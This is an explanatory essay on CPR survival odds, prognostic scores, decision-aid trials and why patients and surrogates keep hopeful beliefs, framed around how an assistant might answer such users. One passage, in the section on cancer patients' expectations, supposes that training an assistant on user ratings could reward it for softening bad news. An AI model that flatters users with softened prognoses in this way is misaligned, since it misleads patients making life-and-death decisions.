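According to RDocumentation, a reference site for statistical software, a score from −5 to 13 means a chance of 3% to 15%, and scores of 24 or higher fall in the lowest band. Anna's chance is therefore above 15%, while Ruth's is below 1%. If an assistant told both women that about a quarter of hospital patients survive CPR, it would badly mislead Ruth.

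Their age adds nothing to the 40-point gap, and brain function accounts for 15 of those points. If Ruth were just as ill but had no dementia, she would score 12 and have a chance between 3% and 15%.

Researchers often use 14 points as a cutoff. Becker and colleagues excluded patients who scored 14 or more from their trial, on the grounds that these patients had a less than 1.7% chance of surviving with minimal disability. In the published bands, scores from 14 to 23 correspond to a 1% to 3% chance, so 1.7% is probably closer to an average for such patients than to a maximum.

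The woman with the advance directive can't calculate her GO-FAR score because she is at home, and the score requires a reason for admission and her blood pressure just before the arrest. If she told an assistant that she was healthy and lived independently, it could reasonably say that her chance was probably closer to Anna's than to Ruth's, but it would have no basis for a precise percentage.

### Are the predictions any good?

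A score can rank patients well and still give them the wrong percentages. Becker and colleagues cite a pooled analysis of five groups of patients in which GO-FAR had a concordance statistic of 0.78. This means that between a patient who survived in good condition and one who didn't, the survivor has the better score about 78% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The statistic would be the same if every predicted chance were twice as high as it should be.

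Karim and colleagues also checked the percentages, using 647 cardiac arrests in Swedish hospitals to compare GO-FAR 2, an updated version of the score, with a Swedish score called PIHCA. The two ranked patients about equally well, with concordance statistics of 0.70 and 0.73. But PIHCA gave 33 patients a less than 3% chance of surviving with good brain function. We would expect at most one of them to do so, but four did, or about one in eight.

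There were only 33 patients, so the true rate could be anywhere from 3% to 28%. None had a DNR order, and their doctors may have seen something promising that the score leaves out. Still, a doctor who used the 3% line to withhold CPR would have been wrong about four people. PIHCA did better at that line when its developers first tested it, with about 3% of the low-scoring patients surviving in good condition. One of the hospitals had since changed which patients it admitted, which may have contributed to the difference, since a score can become less accurate as the patients change.

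Doctors who predict without a score don't seem to do better. Karim and colleagues cite studies in which doctors' predictions of survival after a cardiac arrest in hospital were unreliable and sometimes no better than chance. When doctors in a survey read the same short case descriptions, their estimates varied widely. In a 2000 study of a different kind of prediction, Nicholas Christakis and Elizabeth Lamont found that doctors tended to overestimate how long their hospice patients would live.

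An assistant has good reason to send the woman to her doctor. The doctor knows her heart, kidneys and medical history, which determine which group she belongs in. But the doctor's unaided guess at a percentage may be no more reliable than a published rate for that group.

### Room for hope, and room for excuses

An accurate figure can also sound worse than it is. In 1982 the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould learned that he had abdominal mesothelioma, a rare cancer, and read that patients lived for a median of eight months after diagnosis. In his essay "The Median Isn't the Message" (1985), he explains that this didn't mean he would be dead in eight months, because half of all patients outlive the median, some by years. If five patients live for 2, 5, 8, 30 and 200 months, for example, the median is 8 but the mean is 49. Gould was fairly young and his doctors had found the disease early,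 so he had reason to expect to live well beyond the median, and he lived for another twenty years.

Survival to discharge is a yes-or-no outcome, so it has no such tail. With CPR, the room for hope comes from differences between people like Anna and people like Ruth. Gould's reasoning is also easy to misuse, since almost anyone can find a reason to think she is an exception. Readers know Gould's essay but don't hear about the patients who reasoned as he did and died within the year. A reason to expect an exception should count only if people who share the relevant characteristic have done better, and an assistant can ask whether anyone has checked.

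Founders of new firms tend to make the same mistake. US Bureau of Labor Statistics figures have long shown that roughly half of new business establishments are still open after five years. When Cooper, Woo and Dunkelberg surveyed new business owners in the 1980s, the owners thought their own firms had a much better chance of success than similar firms. Any one of them could have been right, but if half the firms in a group will close, their average chance of survival can't be nine in ten.

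The reference class is less clear for a new business than for a patient. A café and a dental practice are both new businesses, but they may have different odds of survival. "Still open" is also an imperfect measure of success, because some owners close a profitable business to retire and others keep a failing one going. Founders can also change their odds, such as by finding customers before signing a lease. An assistant should therefore state confidently that many new businesses close, but be much more tentative about whether the user's will.

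### Can an assistant trust its own estimate?

For many questions there is no registry to quote, so an assistant has to estimate the odds itself. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 gives one reason for caution about such estimates. The model's confidence closely matched its accuracy on multiple-choice exam questions before OpenAI trained it to behave as an assistant, but the match was worse afterwards. Models have improved a lot since then, so we can't infer from this result how well calibrated today's assistants are, but it shows that training a model to be a useful assistant can make its calibration worse.

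A model's exam results are also a poor guide to how well it estimates prognosis. An exam question has a settled answer that the model may have learned, while nobody knows in advance whether a particular patient will survive. Researchers could test an assistant's medical odds by comparing them with the outcomes of several thousand patients, much as Karim and colleagues did for PIHCA. They should test the replies that users read, including phrases such as "unlikely" and "I'm fairly confident", because a well-calibrated number inside the model doesn't help a user who misunderstands the words.

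Without that kind of evidence for the question at hand, it is safer for an assistant to quote a published rate and say which people it describes. If the assistant then adjusts the rate for the user's circumstances, it should say that the adjustment is its own judgement.

### How firmly to speak

An assistant can tell the 74-year-old plainly that most people who get CPR don't survive to go home. Even if the true American survival rate outside hospital were double the published one, about four in five patients would still die. In British hospitals, 52.9% of patients with the most common shockable rhythms survived to discharge, but fewer than one in five hospital patients had such a rhythm, and she can't plan on being one of them.

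The assistant can be nearly as firm about the general figures if it gives the country and the year. In the United States, about one in ten people who have a cardiac arrest outside hospital survive to discharge, as do about one in four who have one in hospital.

The assistant should be much less sure of her personal chance, and how much this matters depends on the lowest chance of going home for which she would want CPR. If she would want it only with at least an even chance, the general figures are probably enough for her to decide, since her own chance would have to be several times the usual rate outside hospital to change the answer. If she would accept a chance of 1 in 20, CPR could be worth it to her if she is like Anna but not if she is like Ruth, so the assistant would need to ask about her health before it could say anything useful about her choice.

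## Does telling people the true odds change what they choose?

Accurate figures about CPR should change the choices of people whose lowest acceptable chance of success lies between the chance they believed in and the real one. Researchers have measured how many people change their minds by telling patients the odds and recording what they chose.

Murphy and colleagues (1994), in *The influence of the probability of survival on patients' preferences*, interviewed 287 patients with an average age of 77 at a geriatrics practice in Denver. When asked whether they would want CPR if their hearts stopped during an acute illness, 41% said yes. After they learned that the chance of survival to discharge was 10% to 17%, only 22% wanted it. For a chronic illness that left them less than a year to live, the share who wanted CPR fell from 11% to 5% after they learned that the chance of survival was 0%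 to 5%.

The figures roughly halved the demand for CPR in both cases. But most patients had turned it down before they heard any figures, and the type of illness made a bigger difference. Changing the acute illness to a chronic one lowered the share who wanted CPR by 30 percentage points, while the survival figures for acute illness lowered it by 19. (Some patients may have guessed that CPR works less often in people who are already dying, so part of the 30 points could also be due to the odds.)

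The 22% who still wanted CPR may have taken the true odds into account. By the decision-threshold formula, a 17% chance of survival is worth taking for anyone who values survival at least five times as much as they mind a failed attempt.

Murphy and colleagues had no control group. An interviewer who asks a question, supplies a discouraging number and then asks again may seem to be hinting at the right answer. The choices were also hypothetical, so patients could change them without consequences.

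### What the pooled trials found

Randomised trials deal with the first of these problems by comparing patients who receive the information with similar patients who don't. *Association of Communication Interventions to Discuss Code Status With Patient Decisions* (Becker, Lecheler and colleagues, 2019) pooled 11 such trials with 1,463 patients, most of them older or seriously ill. Most trials tested a video about CPR, while others tested written information or a planning interview. In the comparison groups, 53.6% of patients wanted CPR, against 38.6% of those who received the extra information. The pooled risk ratio was 0.70, so for every 100 patients who would otherwise have wanted CPR, about 70 still did.

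Results varied widely between trials. Demand for CPR clearly fell in six but not in the other five, and the reviewers calculated that 81% of the variation was due to real differences rather than chance. Yet they pooled the results as if the effect were the same in every trial, so their margin of error, 0.63 to 0.78, is probably too narrow.

The effect was larger in the more rigorous trials, with a risk ratio of 0.52 compared with 0.87 in the rest. This is reassuring because weak methods often exaggerate results. But two research groups led by El-Jawahri and Volandes ran four of the five rigorous trials, and they generally found stronger effects than other groups did. We can't tell whether their better methods or something particular to their videos explains the difference.

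Shu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *The effectiveness of video decision aid on advance care planning*, pooled 14 randomised trials of videos and found that people who watched one were about half as likely as controls to want CPR (risk ratio 0.54). The 2019 review found a similar risk ratio for video trials, 0.56, but the two reviews probably include many of the same trials, so their agreement adds little evidence. Shu and colleagues caution that the trials differed considerably.

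### Is it the numbers or the pictures?

For trials without a video, the risk ratio in the 2019 review was 1.03, which means no effect. This is only weak evidence that an assistant answering in text would have no effect, because there were just three such trials and at least two of them tested much more than telling people the odds. Kirchhoff and colleagues (2012) had a trained facilitator spend an hour and a half helping patients with kidney or heart failure plan their care. Stein and colleagues (2013) gave people with advanced cancer a pamphlet and a discussion with a psychologist about what they valued.

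Trials that compare patients who only hear about CPR with patients who also see it are more informative. Becker and colleagues describe several in their 2019 review. Volandes and colleagues (2012) found that 38 of 80 patients with advanced cancer wanted CPR after a spoken description, compared with 14 of 70 after a three-minute video. Richardson-Royer and colleagues (2018) read a script to 100 hospital patients over 65 and also showed half of them a video. In each half, 39 of 50 patients wanted CPR. Epstein and colleagues (2013) presented the same script to one group as a video and to another as a spoken account. The groups scored equally well on a knowledge test, and nearly the same share of each wanted CPR (17% and 16%).

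Pictures sometimes make a large difference and sometimes none. The videos typically showed chest compressions on a mannequin, and some showed a real patient on a ventilator. A survival figure lowers p, the patient's estimate of the chance that CPR will succeed. Pictures of the procedure may instead raise C, the harm she expects from a failed attempt, and so raise her decision threshold. Either change can lead her to refuse CPR, and she may need both the figure and the pictures to make a good decision.

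But pictures are harder to check for fairness than numbers. Anyone can compare a figure like "18 in 100" with a registry, but there is no similar standard for how distressing a video of CPR should be. Critics argue that the videos may push patients towards a particular choice. An assistant that describes CPR in words faces a milder version of this problem when it decides whether to mention broken ribs.

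### Decision aids for other choices

The Cochrane review, *Decision aids for people facing health treatment or screening decisions*, covers trials of aids for 71 decisions, most often about heart treatment or cancer screening. On average, people who used an aid scored 12 points higher out of 100 on knowledge tests than people who had usual care. They also felt better informed and clearer about what mattered to them.

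The reviewers also found that people who used an aid were 75% more likely to make choices that were both informed and consistent with their values, although the reviewers have only moderate confidence in this result. This measure is useful because it doesn't depend on which option people choose, so a patient who learns the true odds of CPR and still wants it can count as a success.

In 22 of the studies, researchers asked people whether they regretted their decisions and found no difference between those who had used an aid and those who hadn't. Using an aid during an appointment made it only a minute and a half longer on average.

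### The Swiss trial

The trial of code status discussions that Becker and colleagues published in April 2025 included more patients than the 11 pooled trials combined. They ran it on the general medical wards of six Swiss teaching hospitals between 2019 and 2023. They randomly assigned residents (doctors in training) rather than individual patients, because a doctor who had learned a new way to discuss CPR would find it hard not to use it with patients in the comparison group.

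The 106 residents in the shared decision-making group attended a one-hour workshop, where they learned what affects a patient's chances after CPR and practised on a simulated patient. They used the picture-based decision aid and a five-part checklist called CLEAR. The checklist prompted them to involve the patient in the conversation, explain CPR and its likely results, ask what the patient wanted and why, record the decision, and check for an existing advance directive.

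An instructor then accompanied each resident to at least three real conversations and gave feedback. The other 100 residents also had an hour's training, but it covered general skills such as organising information and responding to emotions. They received no checklist or decision aid.

Each resident was supposed to discuss code status with 10 to 15 newly admitted patients over three weeks. The patients were 68 years old on average, and most had several illnesses. The researchers excluded people with dementia or delirium, and those with a very low chance of a good outcome after CPR.

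| Outcome | Shared decision-making | General workshop |
|---|---|---|
| Chose DNR | 50.0% | 37.2% |
| DNR on record 30 days after leaving hospital | 48.0% | 36.7% |
| Would accept a ventilator in other emergencies | 65.7% | 72.0% |
| Would accept intensive care in other emergencies | 79.1% | 82.5% |
| Uncertainty about the decision (0–100) | 14.4 | 21.8 |
| Knowledge of CPR (0–6) | 4.0 | 3.2 |
| Involvement in the decision (0–100) | 76.6 | 58.6 |
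| Disturbed by the discussion (0–10) | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| Fear of having a cardiac arrest (0–10) | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| Felt under pressure (0–10) | 0.7 | 0.4 |

The training raised the share of patients who chose DNR by about 13 percentage points, so roughly one patient in eight presumably would have wanted CPR with a doctor from the other group. As far as the averages can show, the rest would have made the same choice either way.

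Patients in the shared decision-making group were also surer of their choices. Uncertainty in the table is the score on the Decisional Conflict Scale, a questionnaire on which 25 or more indicates meaningful doubt. About 21% of the patients whose doctors had the new training scored that high, compared with 37% of the others. If the figures had only lowered patients' confidence in CPR without helping them decide, we would expect them to have more doubt than the others.

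However, they felt slightly more pressure, by 0.3 points out of 10, a difference too large to put down to chance. The average score was very low but the scores varied widely, which suggests that most patients felt no pressure and a few felt a good deal. Whether a higher rate of DNR orders is a success depends partly on how those few patients came to their decisions.

Half the patients in the shared decision-making group still chose CPR, and many of them had good reason to. Based on their GO-FAR scores, nearly half of the patients the researchers later followed up had about a 27% chance of surviving an arrest in good condition, while the others had about a 9% chance.

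The trial shows that the whole package changed people's choices, but it doesn't show which part was responsible. The patients saw pictures and a graph of outcomes. Their doctors had practised asking about values, and an instructor watched some of the conversations. The researchers did not collect detailed data on what the doctors said. Some doctors in the comparison group may have given survival figures too, in which case the trial understates the effect of hearing them.

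The patients' higher knowledge scores don't necessarily mean that they had a more accurate idea of the odds, because the test covered how CPR works as well as how often it succeeds. To isolate the effect of the figures, researchers would have to train two groups of doctors identically and have only one group tell patients the chance of survival.

Becker and colleagues acknowledge that doctors may have behaved differently because instructors were observing them, and that the trial did not measure regret. The Bottom Line's *Shared Decision Making in Resuscitation Decisions*, a clinicians' appraisal of the trial, adds that patients answered the questionnaires within a day of the discussion and might have felt differently with more time to reflect. It is also unclear whether the residents would have kept their new habits beyond three weeks.

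### Three years later

*Does Checklist-Guided Shared Decision Making Have a Sustained Effect on Code Status* (Bissmann, Zumbrunn and colleagues, 2026) followed up the Swiss patients an average of 3.2 years later. Of the 1,954 who had given interviews in the original trial, 604 had died. Among the 1,340 whose records the researchers could analyse, 36.1% of the shared decision-making group had a DNR order, compared with 29.8% of the other group.

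The researchers compare the 36% with the original 50% and suggest that the effect may have weakened over time. But the survivors were healthier than the original patients, so fewer of them would have chosen DNR at the start. We can work out the survivors' original choices from the researchers' counts of how many people switched in each direction. Among survivors, about 42.5% of the shared decision-making group had originally chosen DNR, compared with 27.5% of the other group. The gap between the groups shrank from 15 points to about 6.

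Shared decision-making doesn't seem to have made patients much more likely to regret choosing DNR. In that group, 22% of patients with DNR orders switched back to CPR, compared with 19% in the other group. The difference in raw numbers was larger, 64 patients compared with 33, mostly because more patients in the shared decision-making group had DNR orders. Bissmann and colleagues suggest that some of the 64 may have first decided while distressed or acutely ill.

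The groups differed more in how many people switched from CPR to DNR. Of those who first chose CPR, 10% in the comparison group later switched, but only 5% in the shared decision-making group did. The training may have led some patients to make a decision in hospital that they would otherwise have made a year or two later.

By this time, the patients had forgotten most of what they had learned. Both groups averaged 2.5 out of 6 on the knowledge test, and only about a third of those interviewed by telephone remembered the original discussion. People can evidently stick with a decision after forgetting the facts behind it.

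The 74-year-old writing her advance directive may not remember the true odds an assistant tells her today when she next looks at the document. The assistant could suggest that she add a sentence stating the chance of survival she had in mind and why she would accept it. She could later check whether she still agrees, and her daughter would know what she believed when she wrote it.

### When doctors expect CPR to fail

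*Checklist-Guided Code Status Discussions* (Arpagaus, Arpagaus and colleagues, 2025) reports on a companion trial at the same hospitals, with 177 patients for whom the researchers judged CPR futile because of a GO-FAR score of 14 or more or severe frailty. Residents in one group used a different checklist, called GUIDE. Its central message was that the medical team would not attempt resuscitation and would focus on palliative care, so the doctors were explaining a medical decision more than offering a choice.

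In the checklist group, 89% of patients had a DNR order, compared with 82% with usual care. Chance could easily explain a difference that size in such a small trial. There was also little room for the rate to rise, since most patients with usual care already had DNR orders.

In the checklist group, 36% of patients wanted intensive care, compared with 52% in the other group. This difference only just reached statistical significance, and the researchers describe their findings as exploratory. Patients in the two groups reported similar levels of distress. Doctors who used the checklist found the conversations easier, rating their difficulty at 3.5 out of 10, compared with 4.7 in the other group.

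The trial applied "futile" to patients with a wide range of prospects. More than a third had GO-FAR scores corresponding to about a 9% chance of a good outcome and entered the trial because they were severely frail. Arpagaus and colleagues also warn that CPR results may have improved since Ebell's team developed the score. If a user says her doctors consider CPR futile, an assistant therefore can't infer a precise percentage from the word. It could suggest that she ask them what outcome they expect and how sure they are.

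### When information changes little

Some patients learn the odds and still make the same choice. In a trial that Becker and colleagues include in their 2019 review, Yamada and colleagues (1999) gave veterans aged 70 or over a handout about CPR, along with a handout and a film about advance directives. Afterwards 63% of them estimated CPR survival correctly, compared with 32% of veterans who had only the handout about directives. But 76% of the better-informed group still wanted CPR, compared with 81% of the others. The reviewers considered this trial to be at high risk of bias, but its results are a useful warning against treating an unchanged choice as proof of an unchanged belief. (Some people also keep the belief itself, for reasons that have little to do with how clearly anyone explains the figure.)

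Wilson and colleagues (2015) found something similar in intensive care. Patients and surrogates who watched an eight-minute video about CPR knew more about it than those who received only a pamphlet and the usual discussions. About 5% of the video group changed their preference, compared with 6% of the others.

Kobewka, Heyland and colleagues (2021), in *Randomized Controlled Trial of a Decision Support Intervention About Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation*, recruited 200 seriously ill hospital patients whose care plans included CPR. Half watched a CPR video and completed an exercise to clarify their values. They felt much better informed about their options than the other patients, but two weeks later 17% of each group had an order against CPR.

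This is weaker evidence against decision aids than it looks. The margin of error allows for an increase of up to about 10 percentage points, close to the 13-point increase in the Swiss trial. Kobewka and colleagues also left out anyone who had already decided against CPR, so the remaining patients may have been harder to persuade. And they counted orders in the medical record, which would miss any patient who changed her mind without anyone updating her order.

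PROVEN, a trial in American nursing homes, showed even more clearly that providing videos may not change care. Researchers gave about a third of the 360 homes tablets with five short videos about care planning, which staff were meant to offer to residents or the relatives who made decisions for them. *Effect of advance care planning video on do-not-hospitalize orders* (McCreedy, Yang and colleagues, 2022) reports that only 21.9% of residents with advanced illness, or their relatives, watched one. The programme did not reduce hospital transfers. IMPACT Collaboratory's *Mitchell and Mor share results of PROVEN trial on advance care planning* mentions this low and uneven use as a possible explanation.

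McCreedy and colleagues did find some effect on written orders in the 110 homes that consistently kept electronic records of residents' wishes. Among long-stay residents with advanced illness, 9.3% in homes with the videos acquired an order not to send them to hospital, compared with 4.2% in the other homes. About 28% of residents in both groups still went to hospital at least once during the following year. An earlier trial of the same programme, EVINCE, found no effect even on the orders, but about half of its residents already had one when the trial began.

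These nursing-home results are about hospital transfers rather than CPR, and relatives often had to make the decisions because many residents had advanced dementia. The results are therefore a poor guide to how patients respond when told the odds of surviving CPR. They do show that a lot can go wrong between preparing good information and changing what happens to a patient.

Having someone present the information in person may help. *Video Intervention and Goals-of-Care Documentation in Hospitalized Older Adults* describes a trial with 10,802 patients aged 65 or over in two American hospitals, where palliative care educators delivered the videos. Staff recorded goals of care for more patients in the units that used the videos, but this doesn't show that patients changed their minds. There is less evidence for older people in hospital after an injury. *Advancing Discussions Using a Video-Based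 Support Tool About End-of-Life Care (ADVISE)* (Fajemisin, Karpe and colleagues, 2026) describes plans to test a CPR video with these patients, their surrogates and the staff who treat them.

An assistant avoids one of the problems in the nursing homes because it is already talking to the person who needs the information. But if the 74-year-old learns the odds and decides against CPR, the people who would treat her won't know unless she changes her directive and tells her doctor.

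## Why do some people hear the number and keep the belief?

A person who learns the odds and still wants CPR may think that a small chance of going home is worth taking. Other people learn the odds and keep expecting something better. Many of them understood the figure and disagreed with it, so repeating it will help only those who missed or misread it the first time.

### When the number never arrives

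The best-known failure is SUPPORT, an American trial that Connors, Dawson and colleagues published in 1995 as *A controlled trial to improve care for seriously ill hospitalized patients*. It covered 4,804 patients with life-threatening illnesses at five teaching hospitals. The researchers gave the doctors in one group forecasts of each patient's chance of surviving the next six months and of the likely results of CPR. A specially trained nurse also talked with patients, families and staff to learn what the patients wanted and explain what was likely to happen.

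Care barely changed. In the group with the nurse, doctors wrote DNR orders no more often and no earlier than in the comparison group, and dying patients spent about as long in intensive care, on a ventilator or in a coma. With the nurse, 40% of patients discussed their wishes about CPR with a doctor, compared with 37% without.

The forecasts went to the doctors, and most patients never had the conversation in which a doctor might have shared the forecast, so we can't conclude that the patients ignored the odds.

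Information didn't always reach the doctors either. *Description of the SUPPORT Intervention* (Murphy, Kreling and colleagues, 2000) reports that the forecasts arrived on time in 83% of cases. Patients' own accounts of what they wanted were unavailable in the first week in 56% of cases and reached the staff on time in only 39% of the rest, or about one patient in six overall. The paper still concludes that the nurses carried out the programme "vigorously and completely".

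In *Ineffectiveness of the SUPPORT Intervention* (2000), Lynn, DeVries and colleagues examined ten of the critics' explanations for the failure, including that doctors ignored the nurses and that the information was hard to use. They judged each one inadequate. Both papers share authors with the original trial, so neither is an independent assessment.

An assistant talks directly to the user, so it wouldn't rely on a busy doctor to pass the figure on, but patients who have talked directly with their doctors can still be mistaken. *Patients' Expectations about Effects of Chemotherapy for Advanced Cancer* (Weeks, Catalano and colleagues, 2012) surveyed 1,193 Americans who had chosen chemotherapy for lung or colorectal cancer that had already spread. In such cases, chemotherapy can extend life by weeks or months but can't cure the cancer. Interviewers asked patients how likely they had thought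 a cure was after talking with their doctors. The right answer was "not at all likely", but 69% of those with lung cancer and 81% of those with colorectal cancer didn't give it.

These percentages count people as mistaken if they answered "a little likely" or said they didn't know. Even a small error can matter. Weeks and colleagues cite earlier studies in which patients would accept toxic treatment for a 1% chance of cure, but not for a substantially longer life with no chance of cure. For someone with those values, the difference between no chance and a slight chance could determine whether they accept treatment.

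The researchers did not record what the doctors had said. According to other studies they cite, cancer doctors usually do tell patients when a disease is incurable. In one study, a researcher observed doctors and patients moving quickly from the prognosis to the treatment schedule, and the patients came away with false hope. A review of earlier research, *The Effect of Prognostic Communication on Patient Outcomes in Palliative Cancer Care*, describes a study in which patients were more likely to agree with their doctor about the chance of cure if the doctor had made at least one pessimistic remark. Optimistic remarks and remarks about uncertainty made no difference.

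Among patients with lung cancer who gave their doctors a perfect score for communication, 74% were wrong about the chance of cure, compared with 61% of those who gave less than 80 out of 100. Patients may have preferred doctors who softened the news, or hopeful patients may have given higher scores. If the first explanation is right, developers who train an assistant on users' ratings could end up rewarding it for softening bad news too.

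### Telling misunderstanding from disbelief

Suppose a doctor thinks a patient has a 50% chance of living another year, and the patient's daughter says it is 70%. She may not know what the doctor thinks, or she may know and disagree. To find out which, researchers ask her what she thinks the chance is and what she thinks the doctor would say. If she guesses that the doctor would say 70%, she has misunderstood the doctor, but if she guesses 50%, she knows the doctor's estimate and doesn't believe it.

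In *Prevalence of and Factors Related to Discordance About Prognosis* (2016), White, Ernecoff and colleagues asked 229 surrogate decision-makers for patients on ventilators in San Francisco to estimate the patient's chance of survival and to guess the doctor's estimate. In 122 cases, the surrogate's and doctor's estimates differed by at least 20 percentage points. Among the 110 of these cases with complete answers, 103 surrogates had misjudged the doctor's estimate, and 72 disagreed with what they believed that estimate to be. Most of the 110 had done both.

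The count of 103 probably makes misunderstanding look too important, because it includes surrogates who were only slightly wrong about the doctor's estimate. One in five surrogates also reported no conversation about prognosis, so some of them could only guess what the doctor thought.

Averages better indicate how much each problem contributes. In *Assessment of Discordance Between Physicians and Family Members Regarding Prognosis*, Kiker, Rutz Voumard and colleagues (2021) asked families about patients with severe brain injuries. *Effects of a Personalized Web-Based Decision Aid for Surrogate Decision Makers* (Cox, White and colleagues, 2019) reports a randomised trial with the families of 277 patients who had needed a ventilator for a long time. Half the families used a web tool that estimated the patient's own chance of surviving a year, explained the treatment options and included questions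 about the patient's values. All the families were then supposed to meet the staff. The averages for this trial come from a summary of its online supplement by the palliative care doctor Drew Rosielle, in *Decision-Making in the ICU* (2019).

| Average estimate of the chance of a good outcome (%) | Doctor's estimate | Family's guess at the doctor's estimate | Family's own estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
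| Independent about six months after a brain injury (Kiker and colleagues) | 33 | 42 | 54 |
| Alive after a year, usual care (Cox and colleagues) | about 50 | about 67 | about 70 |
| Alive after a year, web tool (Cox and colleagues) | about 50 | about 58 | about 70 |

In the brain injury study, families were 21 points more hopeful than doctors. Misunderstanding of the doctor's estimate accounted for 9 of those points and disbelief in it for 12. In the usual-care group of the web tool trial, nearly all of the gap was misunderstanding. The tool cut the misunderstanding from about 17 points to 8, so families had a better idea of what the doctor thought, but their own estimates didn't fall.

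They were also wrong, at least on average. Rosielle notes that 40% of the patients died within six months, so at most 60% could have been alive after a year. The typical relative was even more hopeful than the averages suggest, since the median estimate was 86% with the tool and 92.5% without it.

In the group with the tool, 43% of relatives favoured more aggressive treatment than they themselves said the patient would have wanted. Rosielle thinks doctors are wrong to expect frightened, grieving families to combine a forecast with a patient's values and choose logically, and he blames his own profession for demanding it. He may be right about many of these families. But the same doctors and nurses may have treated patients in both groups and applied what they learned from the tool to both, which would have hidden some of its effect. The tool also left relatives slightly less torn about their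 decisions.

Doctors find it hard to tell whether a family has misunderstood them or disagrees with them. When the doctors in Kiker and colleagues' study rated a family's understanding as poor, the family was more likely to disagree with them but no more likely to have misunderstood them. Nurses' ratings did identify the families who had misunderstood. Families can't be relied on to notice their own misunderstandings. In *Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Life-Sustaining Treatment Communication*, a survey of doctors and surrogates, 87.7% of the surrogates rated their own understanding as good or excellent, while 76.4% of the doctors rated surrogates' understanding as fair or worse.

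If a user says her father will probably recover, an assistant could ask what his doctors have told her and then what she expects herself. If she answers "They say 10%, but I think he'll make it", she already knows the figure and the assistant doesn't need to repeat it.

### Reading 5% as 15%

People can also take in the exact words of a forecast and soften their meaning. MDedge's *Surrogates' Emotions Influence Decisions Made for Critically Ill* describes a 2012 test of this by Zier and colleagues. They showed 80 surrogates in San Francisco hospitals 16 statements about a patient's prognosis and asked them to mark what each one meant on a probability scale. The median reading of "90% chance of surviving" was 90%, but for "5% chance of surviving" it was 15%, and at least a quarter of the surrogates put it at 40% or higher.

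If these surrogates were simply bad with numbers, we would expect them to misread both statements. Zier and colleagues interviewed 15 of those who read grim statements too hopefully. These surrogates said they needed to stay optimistic when the outlook was poor, and believed the patient had qualities the doctor didn't know about.

This experiment used written statements, and relatives may respond differently to a doctor in person. *Effect of Intensivist Communication in a Simulated Setting on Interpretation of Prognosis* came closer to a real conversation. In this randomised trial, an intensive care doctor gave relatives of people with a chronic lung disease different answers to the question of what was most likely to happen. Relatives thought the doctor was more optimistic if the doctor answered indirectly or changed the subject to the patient's goals than if the answer was direct. Direct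 answers therefore reduced misunderstanding of the doctor's view, but whichever answer relatives received, about three-quarters were more hopeful than they thought the doctor was.

The wording of a question can also affect the belief a person reports. *Comparison of the accuracy of residents, senior physicians and surrogate decision-makers* reports that the accuracy of surrogates' predictions varied with how the researchers framed the question, particularly when they asked about death. A researcher who asks only one version may therefore mistake an effect of the wording for a settled belief.

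### Why they disagree

Few surrogates rely only on the doctor's forecast. According to *End-of-Life Care Decision-Making in Stroke*, many also consider how the patient looks, their faith and what they know of the patient's will to live. When White and colleagues interviewed 71 surrogates who were more hopeful than the doctor, 34 said they needed to maintain hope, 24 said the patient had special strengths, and 19 gave religious reasons. (Some gave more than one reason.)

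Surrogates who spoke of special strengths were making a factual claim about the patient. One said the patient was a fighter and doctors who had just met him couldn't know it. Such claims are sometimes true, since a relative may have seen the patient recover from earlier illnesses. Other surrogates used what they knew about the patient to reach a gloomier forecast than the doctor's, for example because they doubted a brother had much fight left.

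But families' private knowledge may not be the main reason for the gap. If it were, we might expect about as many surrogates to be gloomier than the doctor as more hopeful, but 43% were at least 20 points more hopeful and only 10% were that much gloomier. The doctors were also better at picking out the patients who would survive, with a concordance statistic of 0.83 compared with 0.74 for the surrogates. The surrogates still did much better than chance, so it would be wrong to dismiss what they know.

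Surrogates often treated hope more as a duty than as a prediction. One said that circling 50% on the form would mean "not putting all my positive energy towards my dad". White and colleagues call this performative optimism, the belief that hopeful thoughts can make a good outcome more likely. They cite an earlier study in which 36 of 45 people in early trials of cancer drugs explained their high expectations this way.

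People who think like this may give a higher number than they privately expect. Weeks and colleagues suspect that some of their cancer patients did this. This makes it hard to know how many people in these studies were badly calibrated and how many were being loyal. An assistant that answers "That's statistically unlikely" may be correcting a statement that the user didn't mean as a forecast.

Religious surrogates may accept everything the doctor says about medicine. One parent distinguished between what the doctor could do for his patient and what God could do. The parent can't learn what God could do from a survival rate, but still needs the rate to decide what to ask of the doctor.

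Distrust of doctors came up less often. Some surrogates thought doctors were pessimistic by nature or had been hardened by seeing so many patients die. Several families in Kiker and colleagues' study thought doctors sounded gloomy because they were being careful about what they didn't know. In Zier's interviews, some people doubted that any doctor could predict survival. According to MDedge, Zier and colleagues respond that such general distrust should make people's interpretations vary at random, but the interpretations they collected tended to be hopeful.

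General distrust can't explain why the median reading of a statement like "5% chance of surviving" was 15%. Random errors would raise the average, because there is so little room below 5%, but they would leave about as many readings below 5% as above it. A belief that doctors exaggerate the danger could explain the result. A user might think that an assistant exaggerates danger too, and assume that its developers had made it overcautious.

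The ASCO Post's *Understanding the Discordance About Prognosis Between Clinicians and Terminally Ill Patients* describes a study by Douglas White and colleagues in which 45% of surrogate decision-makers were at least 20 percentage points more optimistic than the doctor. Among patients who died, those with optimistic surrogates spent 56% longer in intensive care before death. The optimism may not have caused the longer treatment, since a relative's devotion to a patient could lead them both to give a high estimate and to ask for more care.

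Partly correcting a belief may be enough to change a decision. According to a commentary on CancerNetwork, the cancer patients in SUPPORT generally overestimated how long they would live, but those who acknowledged even a 10% chance of dying within six months were much more likely to prefer comfort care. An assistant may therefore not need to bring a user all the way to the correct figure.

### Inventors who carried on

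People also persist against the odds outside medicine. Inventors pay a Canadian service, the Inventor's Assistance Program, to tell them how likely their inventions are to succeed commercially. Inventions with its lowest grades have very rarely reached the market. Thomas Åstebro, Scott Jeffrey and Gordon Adomdza surveyed its clients for *Inventor Perseverance After Being Told to Quit* (2007) and found that many of those advised to stop kept spending time or money on their ideas. Inventors who were more optimistic or had already spent a lot spent more after this advice.

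The link with earlier spending suggests that these people kept going because stopping would have meant admitting that the money was gone. They had paid for the assessment, so they presumably didn't regard it as worthless, and loyalty to a dying relative can't explain their behaviour. A patient who has endured months of treatment, or a founder who has remortgaged her house, might have the same motive.

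An inventor may accept the forecast and still keep spending. If she would gain 99 times as much from success as she would lose from failure, she breaks even at a 1 in 100 chance of success, and might rationally carry on at odds that would put most people off. An assistant could ask a founder what she thinks her chances are and how much she is prepared to lose. If she says one in fifty and can afford the loss, she may understand the risk and be choosing to take it.

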